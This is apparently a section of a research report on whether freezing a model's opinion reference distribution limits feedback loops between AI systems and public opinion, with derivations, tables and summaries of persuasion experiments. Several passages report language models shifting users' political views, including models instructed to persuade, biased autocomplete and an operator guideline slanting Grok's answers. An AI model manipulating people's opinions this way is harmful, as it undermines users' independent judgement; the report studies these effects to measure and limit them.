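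In Hardt's result, regularisation controls the feedback, although developers normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise. If β is 2, each round of retraining without a penalty doubles any error, whereas a penalty of δ = 4 reduces the multiplier to 0.4. The endpoint is αf*/(1 + δ − β), so retraining preserves only the direction of the stable signal, and its size depends on the penalty. Hardt describes this as preserving the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers.

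A ranking may be enough for a video platform. Opinion calibration needs the shares themselves. In the simple model, where retraining converges anyway, a needless penalty of δ = 0.5 would move the endpoint from 50% to 22%. (Hardt also shows how to recover the original scale by comparing successive rounds, if the response stays constant.)

None of this helps with an error that repeats. A constant training bias is added to the stable signal in the recursion, so the endpoint becomes (20 + 4)/(1 − 0.6), or 60. Retraining cannot separate the 20 points that come from people's own views from the 4 that the developer adds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a related result by Taori and Hashimoto. In a simple model of bias amplification, consistent calibration, meaning that outputs faithfully reproduce the distribution of the training data, is sufficient for a feedback loop to be stable. A developer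 who could reduce the bias *b* to zero would need a snapshot much less.

### When people and the model trust each other

The analysis so far leaves out people's confidence in their opinions. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) include it in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* and find a threshold beyond which a group settles on a false belief. In their model, one AI adviser and *N* − 1 users all estimate the same unknown quantity from noisy measurements. The AI also receives the users' estimates, and the users receive the AI's but not each other's.

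The AI and its users combine estimates by weighting each one by its *precision*, a measure of confidence equal to one divided by the variance. The AI multiplies each user's reported precision by λ₁, which represents how strongly it learns from human preferences. Each user multiplies the AI's precision by λ₂, which represents trust in the AI.

The trouble is that users treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already contains what they told it. A user who reads that estimate counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident. The AI then learns from the inflated confidence and passes it back. Each round trip multiplies the inherited confidence by

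(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If each round trip multiplies inherited confidence by 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh it, and everyone converges on the true value. If the factor is greater than 1, inherited confidence grows exponentially, while the evidence from measurements grows only in proportion to time. Early noise then determines the answer, and the probability of converging on the truth is zero. In a group of 101, values of λ₁ and λ₂ just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor above 1. If both are 0.2, each round trip quadruples the inherited confidence.

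Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to trust that differs between users and changes slowly. The quantity to watch is then the sum, over all users, of the AI's trust in the user times the user's trust in the AI. They also warn against assuming that a billion users must exceed the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. (Their simulations and their analysis of ChatGPT conversations are separate evidence.)

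Freezing the reference distribution sets λ₁ to zero, so the product is zero however many users there are and however much they trust the model. The threshold doesn't require λ₁ to be zero, though. With 101 participants and λ₂ at 0.2, any λ₁ up to 0.05 would still avoid lock-in, which is one reason to consider mixing a snapshot with newer data.

The theorem fits factual beliefs better than opinions, since it assumes a true value for people to find. No measurement can establish how much people should support school spending. Double counting is still a problem with opinions, however. A developer who treats each new survey as independent confirmation of the model's answers counts those answers as evidence for themselves.

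The two models also differ on what happens after freezing. In the lock-in model, users keep collecting evidence, which eventually outweighs anything a fixed adviser tells them. In the simple model, a frozen error of 10 points keeps opinion at 56 permanently. Real opinions probably vary between these cases. People find out for themselves whether a new bus route works, but many will never have much first-hand evidence about foreign aid.

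### The frozen model goes on persuading

Freezing the reference distribution changes what the developer learns from the public, but people still learn from the model. With repeated error, observed opinion stays at 52.4 instead of 50 for as long as people use the frozen model. It can also move further without any change in the model, because people influence one another.

Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this by asking nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the author's meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions the posts expressed, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism, and the shifts were largely similar across families.

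The researchers then put a fixed AI editor into a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person repeatedly averages an initial opinion with the opinions that neighbours appear to hold, and the AI alters how those opinions appear. Let *h* be the weight that people keep on their initial opinion, and let *r* be the fraction of an opinion that survives editing, with the rest replaced by whatever the AI treats as neutral. If everyone has the same *h* and influence is balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the bias from a single edit, multiplied by

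(1 − h) / (h + (1 − h)(1 − r))

With *h* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.9, the multiplier is 1.9, so a bias of 2 points becomes nearly 4. Each person passes on a slightly altered opinion, and the AI alters it again on the way to the next person. In simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used Google's Gemma 3 to edit their posts on abortion, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That figure depends on the rules and settings the researchers gave the simulated users, so it does not estimate the effect on a real public. But nobody retrained the AI, so a frozen reference could not have prevented the amplification.

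Memory also lets a constant model have a growing effect. The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop that assumption. In *stateful* performative prediction, the next distribution depends on both the model and the current distribution:

d(next) = Tr(d(current); θ)

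Tr is the *transition map*. In one of their examples, the population moves only part of the way to its full response in each round. Suppose it covers a quarter of the remaining distance each time, and the full response to a frozen model is the 52.4 of the example. Observed opinion then goes from 50 to 50.6, 51.1 and 51.4, and reaches 51.8 after five rounds. A developer who tested the model's influence after one round would find a quarter of the eventual effect. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the remedy in this setting, which is to judge a model by its loss on the distribution it would produce if it stayed in use indefinitely.

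Brown and colleagues give another example in which separate groups react to a new model at different speeds. Part of the public may take up chatbots years after the rest, and average opinion would keep shifting until the last group caught up. Brown and colleagues prove that if the transition map is not too sensitive, the population approaches a fixed distribution under repeated use of one model, and that distribution depends only on the model. If the map is too sensitive, even one unchanged model can make the population alternate between two distributions.

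Memory also makes retraining riskier. In one of their examples, the next outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (forecast). Retraining sets the forecast equal to the last outcome, so each change in the outcome is 2ε times the previous change. The process settles only if ε is below ½, whereas without memory the limit for the same loss would be 1.

The simple model's results depend heavily on whether people return to their unassisted opinion each round. Suppose they start from their current opinion instead, so that the new *x* is (1 − *k*) × (old *x*) + *km*. With the repeated error of 4 points, the frozen model now draws opinion all the way to 54. Under retraining, opinion never settles and rises by 2.4 points every round until it nears 100%. With the one-off error, retraining no longer corrects the shift, and opinion stays at 56, while the frozen model pulls it to 60. Hardt's theorem does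 not apply here because it requires a stable signal, and people in this version have none. Freezing prevents the runaway rise, but an inaccurate snapshot does more damage than it did when people returned to their unassisted opinion.

### Routes around a frozen reference

The snapshot replaces only the survey shares. Each new version still trains on recent web text, which contains arguments from people whose views have changed. Final training against the snapshot may correct the model's answers to the questions the snapshot covers, but it has less effect on answers to other questions or on which arguments the model presents first.

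Freezing the reference distribution may also do little to limit bias in tasks other than answering surveys. Tsirtsis and colleagues compared the opinions that models state directly with the bias they introduce when editing, and found only a moderate correlation of 0.41. The models described atheism favourably, for example, but tended to edit posts against it. A developer could match every survey answer to the snapshot and still release a model that biases its users' writing.

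Ratings are a second way to change a model's opinions. A developer can't prevent this simply by removing political questions from the rating work, because raters who judge answers about one subject can change a model's opinions about another. Törnberg and colleagues divided their questions into four broad areas, left one area out of training, and tested the models on that area alone. The two copies of the smallest model in this test, Qwen2.5-1.5B, still disagreed on 34% to 40% of the questions, depending on the prompt format, and kept at least about two-thirds of their partisan difference. The effect was weaker and less regular in the two larger models, and for Mistral-7B it was stable mainly on economic policy and welfare.

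Törnberg and colleagues suggest pooling ratings across political groups. In a small trial with one run per condition, full pooling cut the disagreement between the two copies from 31.9% to 3.8%. Pooling would stop models from moving apart, but if a model has shifted the whole population's opinions, the pooled ratings contain the shift. A snapshot is meant to deal with that second problem.

Current opinion can also reach an answer without any training. A chatbot with live search reads recent posts and articles before it replies, and its operator can change its slant with a line of instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the "Explain this post" feature on the social network X, which uses xAI's model Grok with access to web search and to X itself. They gave it 78 posts on abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok supported the pro-life posts more often than the pro-choice ones.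 The researchers traced the difference to one of X's four guidelines, an instruction to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, they found no statistically significant bias. The model's weights were the same with and without the guideline, so freezing the reference that shaped those weights would have made no difference.

People use more than one company's models, a case that Farina and Perdomo also cover. In the simple model, suppose two companies have equal influence, with the total still 0.6, and both have a training bias of 4. Observed opinion ends at 56 if neither freezes, 53.4 if only one does, and 52.4 if both do. When only one freezes, its model also limits the shift in the public opinion on which the other company retrains. A company with a tenth of the total influence would achieve much less by freezing alone, and opinion would end at 55.2.

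These figures assume that everyone uses both models. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, which Törnberg and colleagues draw on, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. If audiences divide this way, one company's snapshot would restrain the loop mainly among its own users.

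## Whether a frozen reference preserves disagreement

The simple model of influence, x = (1 − k)s + km, tracks a single number, the percentage in favour of a policy. An average like this can stay the same while people's views become more alike. Suppose half a population would rate a policy 2 out of 10 and the other half 8. If everyone moves to 5, the average is still 5, but nobody disagrees any more. Researchers call this loss of variety *homogenisation*. Freezing the reference distribution might hold the average in place without preventing homogenisation.

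### How people influence one another

To study variety, a model has to follow individuals and the people they talk to. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the usual starting point in 1990, and Tsirtsis and colleagues built their AI editor into it. Each person has an *innate opinion*, here a number from 0 to 1, and keeps some attachment to it while listening to others. At every step,

new opinion = (1 − *a*) × innate opinion + *a* × average opinion of the person's contacts

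The number *a* is the person's *peer susceptibility*. If it is 0, people ignore each other. If it is 1, they give their innate opinions no weight and only average each other's opinions, and a connected group then normally ends in full agreement. In between, opinions move closer together, but some disagreement lasts.

Suppose two people listen only to each other, with innate opinions of 0 and 1 and a peer susceptibility of 0.5. After one step, both are at 0.5. They then move part of the way back toward their innate opinions, to 0.25 and 0.75, then closer together again, to 0.375 and 0.625, and eventually settle at 0.333 and 0.667. Talking has reduced the gap between them from 1 to 0.333.

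The model has more evidence behind it than most rival models. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that experiments have validated it for small and medium-sized groups. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) describes one in which 30 groups of four people considered 15 dilemmas about how confident they would need to be before taking a risky option with a high payoff. Participants distributed chips to show how much weight they gave to themselves and each of the others. These groups are much smaller than a national public, so the model is better evidence about mechanisms than about amounts.

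### Adding a platform that retrains

Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics in Learning Systems*, added a platform that predicts each person's opinion and shows that person content to match. Each round has three steps:

1. Each person's starting opinion becomes (1 − *k*) × innate opinion + *k* × prediction, where *k* is the influence strength.
2. People influence one another as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, with these starting opinions in place of the innate ones.
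3. The platform observes the opinions people now express and retrains. In the main case, *perfect prediction*, its next prediction for each person is exactly what that person has just expressed.

Under perfect prediction, the rounds converge to a single performatively stable state if the network is connected and at least one person is not fully susceptible to peers. They converge more slowly when the platform's influence is stronger.

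The main result is that if everyone has the same number of contacts, the same peer susceptibility and the same *k*, the platform leaves the mean opinion unchanged, but the variance (the average squared distance of opinions from their mean) falls as *k* rises. As *k* approaches 1, everyone ends up with the same opinion, whereas without the platform they would go on disagreeing. This holds for any connected network in which people listen to their peers at least a little and keep at least some attachment to their starting opinions.

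Showing people their own opinions makes them agree with each other because the opinion a person expresses already contains some influence from their contacts. When the platform returns that opinion to the person as a starting point, the contacts influence it a second time.

Wu and colleagues also simulated 2,163 connected members of the social network Pokec. They scored what members had written about smoking in their profiles and treated the scores as innate opinions. The simulated people were highly susceptible to the platform (about 0.9 on average) and barely susceptible to each other (about 0.1). The platform observed 80% of them and retrained 30 times. The variance fell to roughly zero whether the platform used perfect prediction, a plain average, linear regression or a small neural network.

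That fall is small in absolute terms, because opinions in this network were close together to begin with. Even with no platform influence, the variance was below 0.02, whereas an even split between 0 and 1 would give 0.25. The susceptibilities are also assumptions, not measurements of Pokec's members. In some further runs with the neural network, opinions followed no clear trend.

### Two people under frozen predictions

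Wu and colleagues do not study a platform that stops retraining, but their equations cover that case. The frozen results below were derived from those equations for this report and are not published findings. The two people are the same as before, with *k* at 0.6, and in every round they talk until their opinions settle.

| What the platform shows each person | Final opinions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
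| Nothing (no platform) | 0.333 and 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Their latest expressed opinion (retraining) | 0.417 and 0.583 | 0.167 |
| The opinion they first expressed (frozen) | 0.400 and 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Their innate opinion (frozen) | 0.333 and 0.667 | 0.333 |
| The average of the two (frozen or retrained) | 0.433 and 0.567 | 0.133 |

Peer influence always reduces the starting gap to a third of its size. With retraining, the final gap *g* must therefore satisfy *g* = ⅓ × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × *g*), which gives 0.167. If the first predictions match the innate opinions, the gap after each of the first four rounds is 0.333, 0.2, 0.173 and 0.168. If a developer freezes the predictions at the opinions first expressed, the gap stays at 0.2, but four-fifths of the fall from 0.333 to 0.167 has already happened.

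In *How predictions drive consensus*, ELLIS Institute Tübingen's plain-language account of the research, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner attribute homogenisation to the way the system adapts to shifting opinions. Adaptation accounts for only a fifth of it here, but that share depends on how strongly the platform and other people influence each person. With the Pokec simulation's average values, a *k* of 0.9 and a peer susceptibility of 0.1, the same two people would end 0.818 apart with no platform, 0.310 with retraining and 0.684 with frozen predictions. Freezing would prevent about three-quarters of the loss. It helps most where people follow the platform closely and take little notice of each other.

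Freezing at innate opinions would preserve all the disagreement that existed without the platform, but surveys don't measure innate opinions. A poll taken before deployment would place these two people at 0.333 and 0.667, after they have talked. Those opinions are unassisted in that the model hasn't influenced them, though other people have. A developer who knew the exact strength of peer influence could recover the innate opinions by tripling the gap. For a real population, the developer would need to know who listens to whom and how much.

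Wu and colleagues consider a platform that freezes only some predictions. It always shows one person the same value and retrains its predictions for the others, in a network where everyone is connected. As a side effect, the fixed value spreads to the whole group, including a person who ignores the platform, and it spreads further the more the others listen to their retrained predictions.

### One answer for everyone

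A feed that knows its users can show each of them something different, but a general chatbot often knows little about who is asking, and post-training tends to narrow its answers towards a single one. Suppose both people receive the average, 0.5. Only the innate part of their starting opinions still differs, so the starting gap is 0.4, and peer influence reduces it to 0.133. Retraining on each person's own opinion would leave more disagreement. Freezing the reference makes no difference here, because the average is 0.5 in every round whether or not the developer measures it again.

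A published theorem about writing style has the same form. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) compares a fixed model that all writers share, a shared model retrained on their output, and personalised models. If all writers conform to the shared model with strength 0.6, the difference between any two of them ends at 40% of the difference between their preferred styles, with or without retraining. Retraining does change the style they gather around. When some writers conform more than others, the two shared models can leave different amounts of diversity, and in simulations of this case the retrained model left less.

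When everyone gets the same answer, how much disagreement survives depends on whether people have views to return to. In *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, Rodrigo (2025) simulated 500 people with no such anchor, who listen only to others whose opinions are close to their own. Left alone, they often settle into separate camps. When an AI "Oracle" told them the community's current average and everyone took it into account, they all converged on one opinion, even if they gave the Oracle a weight of just 1%. Camps could survive if people ignored the Oracle whenever it was too far from their own view. A frozen Oracle, which always gives the same number, would also produce consensus in this model. Neighbours may pull some people away from that number for a while, but the largest distance between anyone's opinion and the number would shrink by at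 least 1% at every step.

A model that gives everyone the most popular answer reduces variety as much as one that gives everyone the average, and it also moves the average. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) calls it *majority-default collapse* when a model concentrates on one option although many people choose others. In GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions from many countries, no answer had more than 60% support in 56.8% of the question–country pairs. Using several companies' models may not help much, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often converge on very similar answers.

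Surveys can make opinions converge in a similar way. In another version of their model, Wu and colleagues let the platform observe only part of the population and show everyone else the average opinion of those it observes. Even someone who ignores all their contacts is then influenced by strangers through the platform. A developer who surveys a few thousand people and serves the result to millions is doing much the same thing as the platform.

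### Random draws and fitted answers

Taken literally, opinion calibration means giving each user an answer drawn at random from the reference distribution, rather than the average or majority answer. Another possibility is to fit the answer to the person, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts as a form of steerable pluralism.

The next table compares the three formats, again using this report's own calculation. The calculation leaves out peer influence, keeps *k* at 0.6, and assumes that people return to their innate opinions before each round and receive one answer per round. Each figure is the remaining variance as a percentage of the variance of innate opinions.

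| Answer format | Frozen reference | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer for everyone | 16% | 16% |
| A random draw for each person | 52% | 25% |
| An answer fitted to each person | 100% | 100% |

With a random draw, people's own views contribute 0.4² = 16% of the original variance and the draws contribute 0.6² = 36%, for a total of 52%. Retraining narrows the distribution of the next draws, which narrows opinion further, until total variance settles at 25% of the original. So in this comparison, a frozen reference helps most when the format is random draws, which is also the format that opinion calibration requires.

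Much of the preserved variety comes from chance, however. In the frozen case, less than a third of the remaining variance comes from people's own opinions, and the rest comes from which answer they happened to get. If people ask repeatedly and each averages ten answers, they all receive something close to the average answer, and the remaining variance falls from 52% of the original to about 20%. Sorensen and colleagues add that randomness is undesirable wherever a developer needs tight control over a model's behaviour.

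Some experimental evidence supports varied answers, although it comes from fiction. Doshi and Hauser had found that writers who received story ideas generated from one uniform prompt wrote more similar stories. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated the task with ideas drawn at random from a pool of 300, which GPT-4o had written in the voices of ten invented personas. The 65 stories by writers with access to these ideas were no more alike than the 32 by writers without it. One analysis found that access to a single idea made stories more varied, but a more conservative test did not confirm this, and the study was small. A varied plot also doesn't put pressure on anyone's convictions, as a political argument might.

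Fitted answers look best in the table because the table leaves out peer influence and gives every format the same *k*. With peer influence, even perfectly fitted answers halved the gap between the two people once the platform retrained. A fitted answer may also be more persuasive. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) used language models to simulate people and found that a neutral model without personalisation changed the outcome of discussion least in groups with mixed views. In like-minded groups, it drew people back from more extreme positions. A platform that fits content to its users can also preserve too much disagreement. *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (Candogan, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) found that a strong platform is likely to produce lasting disagreement with high polarisation, whereas a weak one tends to allow consensus if people with different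 initial opinions are well connected.

When an answer sets out several positions, everyone receives the same text, but readers may take from it whatever suits them instead of moving to the middle. None of these equations describes that. Freezing the shares would matter little for such an answer, because *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that its target is a set of defensible viewpoints and not necessarily their frequencies.

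A snapshot is of limited use for fitting answers to individual users, because it records what share of a group held each view, so a developer can't look up the opinion of the person asking. If the model gives each user the average answer of their age group or party, differences between groups remain unchanged, but the variance within each group falls to 16% because everyone in it receives the same answer.

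## How far language models move opinion

The effect of freezing the reference depends heavily on the influence strength *k*, which nobody has measured for a real public. The nearest evidence comes from randomised experiments in which people rate a political statement before and after talking to a language model about it.

### One conversation with a model told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. In each conversation, the researchers had one of 19 models argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who talked to the most persuasive version of GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to its position than a control group. The difference was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5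 and 9.1 for Grok 3. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. Their study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same statements again. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

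Views of well-known politicians moved less. In an experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved roughly 2 to 4 points towards that candidate, while those who already agreed hardly moved. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* and Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025) disagree about which side's voters moved further. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that about a third of the effect lasted a month, and that a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure produced shifts of more than 10 points. Those shifts were presumably larger because most people had firmer opinions about Trump than about the ballot measure.

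All these models were instructed to take one side, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic want their assistants to give balanced answers on contested questions. Participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The measured effects are therefore probably closer to the maximum effect of one conversation than to the effect of an ordinary one.

They also depend on the details of the model. In the 2025 experiments, two releases of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in a direct comparison. The simple model treats *k* as a constant, but a developer who retrains a language model may change *k* along with its answers.

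Reply length also matters. In the 2026 study, the models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. A model limited to the length and speed of a debater's messages made about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A company could therefore reduce its influence on opinion by shortening replies, without changing the opinions in them.

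### Writing with a model, and a null result

A model can also change opinions without arguing. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those who used a biased writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

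Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports their two experiments with 2,582 participants. An autocomplete tool offered biased suggestions as people typed, and the attitudes they later reported had moved towards the tool's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* gives the shift as about 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. That is an eighth of the scale's range, about as much as a persuasive conversation achieves. Most participants did not notice the bias.

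Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before a conversation gave some protection. Influence may therefore weaken as people learn what to expect from chatbots, though perhaps it weakens less when the model is finishing people's sentences.

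The main null result comes from *Beyond One-Way Influence*, in which 266 Americans each considered one of 50 controversial topics. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o that argued the opposite side. The control group read a fixed statement of the opposing case and could search the web. The researchers measured how far each person's answer moved on a five-point scale, in either direction. The average change was 0.75 points in the control group and 0.87 after a debate, and the adjusted difference of 0.12 was not statistically significant. When the chatbot was given personal details about the participant, the adjusted difference was 0.18, also not significant. The chatbot's position moved by 1.20 points, or 1.46 with personal details.

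This is weaker evidence of harmlessness than it appears, because the comparison is with reading an opposing argument, which may itself have changed some minds. Hackenburg and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in 2025 and found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further on a 100-point scale than a static message did. That is equivalent to 0.12 on a five-point scale, the same as the "null" result. The two measures are not identical, since one ignores direction, but the study with the null result had 266 people, too few to reliably detect an effect that small, and its confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.5.

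The difference between the models may matter more. The persuasion experiments used models instructed to persuade people, while the debating chatbot moved towards the user's view, which left less of an opposing position for the user to move towards.

### Why one conversation does not give *k*

If people start at an average of 50 and a model argues outright for 100, a shift of 12 points covers 24% of the distance. *k* would then be 0.24 if a pollster called right after the conversation, and about 0.04 if the pollster called ten months later.

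People who use chatbots talk to them repeatedly, though, and each conversation may begin before the effect of the last has faded. Let *a* be the fraction of the remaining distance that one conversation covers, and let *r* be the share of a shift that survives until the next conversation. After many conversations, the total shift just after each one, as a fraction of the full distance, approaches

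*a* / (1 − (1 − *a*)*r*)

Just before the next conversation, it is *r* times as large. The table illustrates this for *a* = 0.24 and is not a published result. The first two survival rates come from the two Hackenburg studies, and the weekly one is a guess.

| Time between conversations on the same topic | Share of shift that survives | Shift just after a conversation | Shift just before the next |
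|---|---|---|---|
| Ten months | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| One month | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| One week | 0.70 (assumed) | 0.51 | 0.36 |

A survey reaches people at different points between conversations, so *k* would lie somewhere between the last two columns. If everyone had a monthly conversation of this kind, freezing the reference would lower the final observed opinion by between 0.1 and 0.7 of a point, given a training bias of 4 points. With weekly conversations, the reduction could reach about 2 points. But *k* describes a whole population, so if only one person in ten has these conversations, *k* falls to a tenth of its value, and the reduction is about a hundredth of a point even with weekly conversations.

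The calculation assumes that a fifth conversation is as persuasive as the first, although by then the user may have heard all the arguments. It also assumes that a model with a slight bias shifts people's opinions in proportion to that bias. Nobody appears to have tested either assumption on political opinions. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents a dataset that could help test the first. Its participants discussed one topic, such as climate change, with the same model over four weeks, whereas most earlier studies measured a single exposure.

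The simple model leaves open whether people return to their unassisted opinion between rounds of training. The follow-up surveys show that they mostly do after a single conversation, which makes the version in which retrained models push opinion steadily towards 100% less plausible. However, about 40% of the shift remained after one month in the first study and 14% after roughly ten months in the second, so the decay seems to slow down. A small part of each shift may last for years and accumulate.

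These experiments also leave out most of what people hear from each other. Participants who change their minds go home to friends and relatives who didn't take part, and whose opinions may help pull them back. If everyone uses similar models, those friends and relatives have shifted too, and the effect may fade more slowly or even grow, as it did in Tsirtsis and colleagues' network model. Short conversations with a few thousand volunteers cannot measure this, however large the effect on each volunteer.

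Opinion returns to a developer through behaviour, such as writing posts and rating answers, as well as through surveys. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note earlier evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. A model could therefore change what people tell a pollster without much changing what they post, or the reverse.

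### From people to a model and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced how a bias passed from people to a model and then to other people. Fifty participants looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but participants judged 53% of all sets to be sad. An image classifier trained on those judgments classified 65% of new sets as sad.

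A new group of participants then judged faces and saw the classifier's answer after each judgment. Before working with the classifier, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% by the last block of trials. When people learned from other people's judgments instead, the bias did not grow.

Both the unassisted and the presented judgment are known here, so *k* can be calculated directly. It is 0.42 on average (6.4 points of the 15.4-point gap between people and the classifier) and 0.75 in the last block. These values are very high, but few people have convictions about faces they have only glimpsed, and participants saw the classifier's answer 300 times.

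The training bias, about 12 points, is also much larger than the 4 points in the simple model. Its size depended on how noisy the data were. The classifier kept a 3-point bias when Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with that bias, but it classified every set as sad when they trained it on random labels with the same bias. When data are noisy, a classifier that has to pick one answer has little to base it on except which label is more common. Opinion data are noisy too, since people with similar backgrounds often disagree, so a model trained to give only its best guess would exaggerate a small majority. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the classifier on the second group's judgments, so they observed only one round of the loop.

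Besides proving their theorem about lock-in, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 agents with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each of 200 rounds, an "authority" summarized all the agents' opinions, and the agents revised their views in response. GPT-4.1 Nano played both the agents and the authority. On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average had started near 0.5.

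Most mathematical models in this field would predict that opinions converge on something like the average, so the move to an extreme is surprising. It may be due to the language model rather than to anything about people. Every agent was the same language model, the researchers told agents how much to trust the authority, and no agent received outside evidence or talked to another agent. The simulation shows that such a loop can remove disagreement among copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, but it can't be used to estimate *k* for people.

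### What changed in real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with similar concepts on nearby branches. Their diversity score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

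Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers included every kind of concept, diversity fell in messages to both. The overall trend therefore gives only mixed support to the idea that using chatbots narrows what people talk about.

In a second test, Qiu and colleagues checked whether the trend in diversity changed when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on one of those dates would suggest that the new version caused it. The trend in the diversity of value-related concepts bent downwards at all three switches for which there were data. The result for one switch, to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, was less clear with other measures of diversity. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users individually, to check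 that the change did not come from different people arriving. All six versions of this analysis pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues say they do not yet know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed on the same dates, and people may have moved certain tasks from one model to another, although the researchers doubt that this explains the results for value-related concepts. The test also does not directly show a feedback loop. A new version may give more uniform replies because of a change in post-training, and users' next messages may follow those replies, which would bend the trend even if the new version had learned nothing from opinions that the old one had changed. The subjects people raise with a chatbot are also an imperfect measure of their opinions, because a person could ask about fewer political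 topics without changing their mind about any of them.

### Models trained on their own output

*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies the developer's side by training models over several generations, each on text generated by the previous one. To imitate users who leave a service that works badly for them, the researchers reduced one group's share of the prompts in each generation. They chose the size of this reduction instead of measuring how people react.

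In one task, models continued news articles, half from left-leaning outlets and half from right-leaning ones, and a classifier judged the political leaning of the continuations. The first version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote right-leaning continuations 55.9% of the time, whereas an unbiased model would do so 50% of the time. The table gives the share after three more generations.

| Training text | Each generation continues from the last | Each generation restarts from the base model |
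|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 59.8% | 60.9% |
| Written by the previous model | 71.4% | 64.9% |

Political bias grew fastest when each generation built on the last. In another task, a preference for factual over creative answers also grew. But the gap in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics problems shrank, because the models were getting worse at mathematics overall.

Most of the political bias seems to have come from the machine-written text and little from the simulated users. In a test with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when one group gradually left, and to 74.6% when the mix of groups stayed constant but the prompts were still new each time. The simulated public reaction therefore added no visible bias in that test.

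Wang and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Keeping the original human text and all later data in the training set slowed the growth of political bias but did not reverse it. On the creative-writing task, it worked almost as well as training on human text throughout.
- Generating several candidate answers, choosing the best by a scoring rule and giving more weight to the shrinking group was the most effective remedy on the news task.
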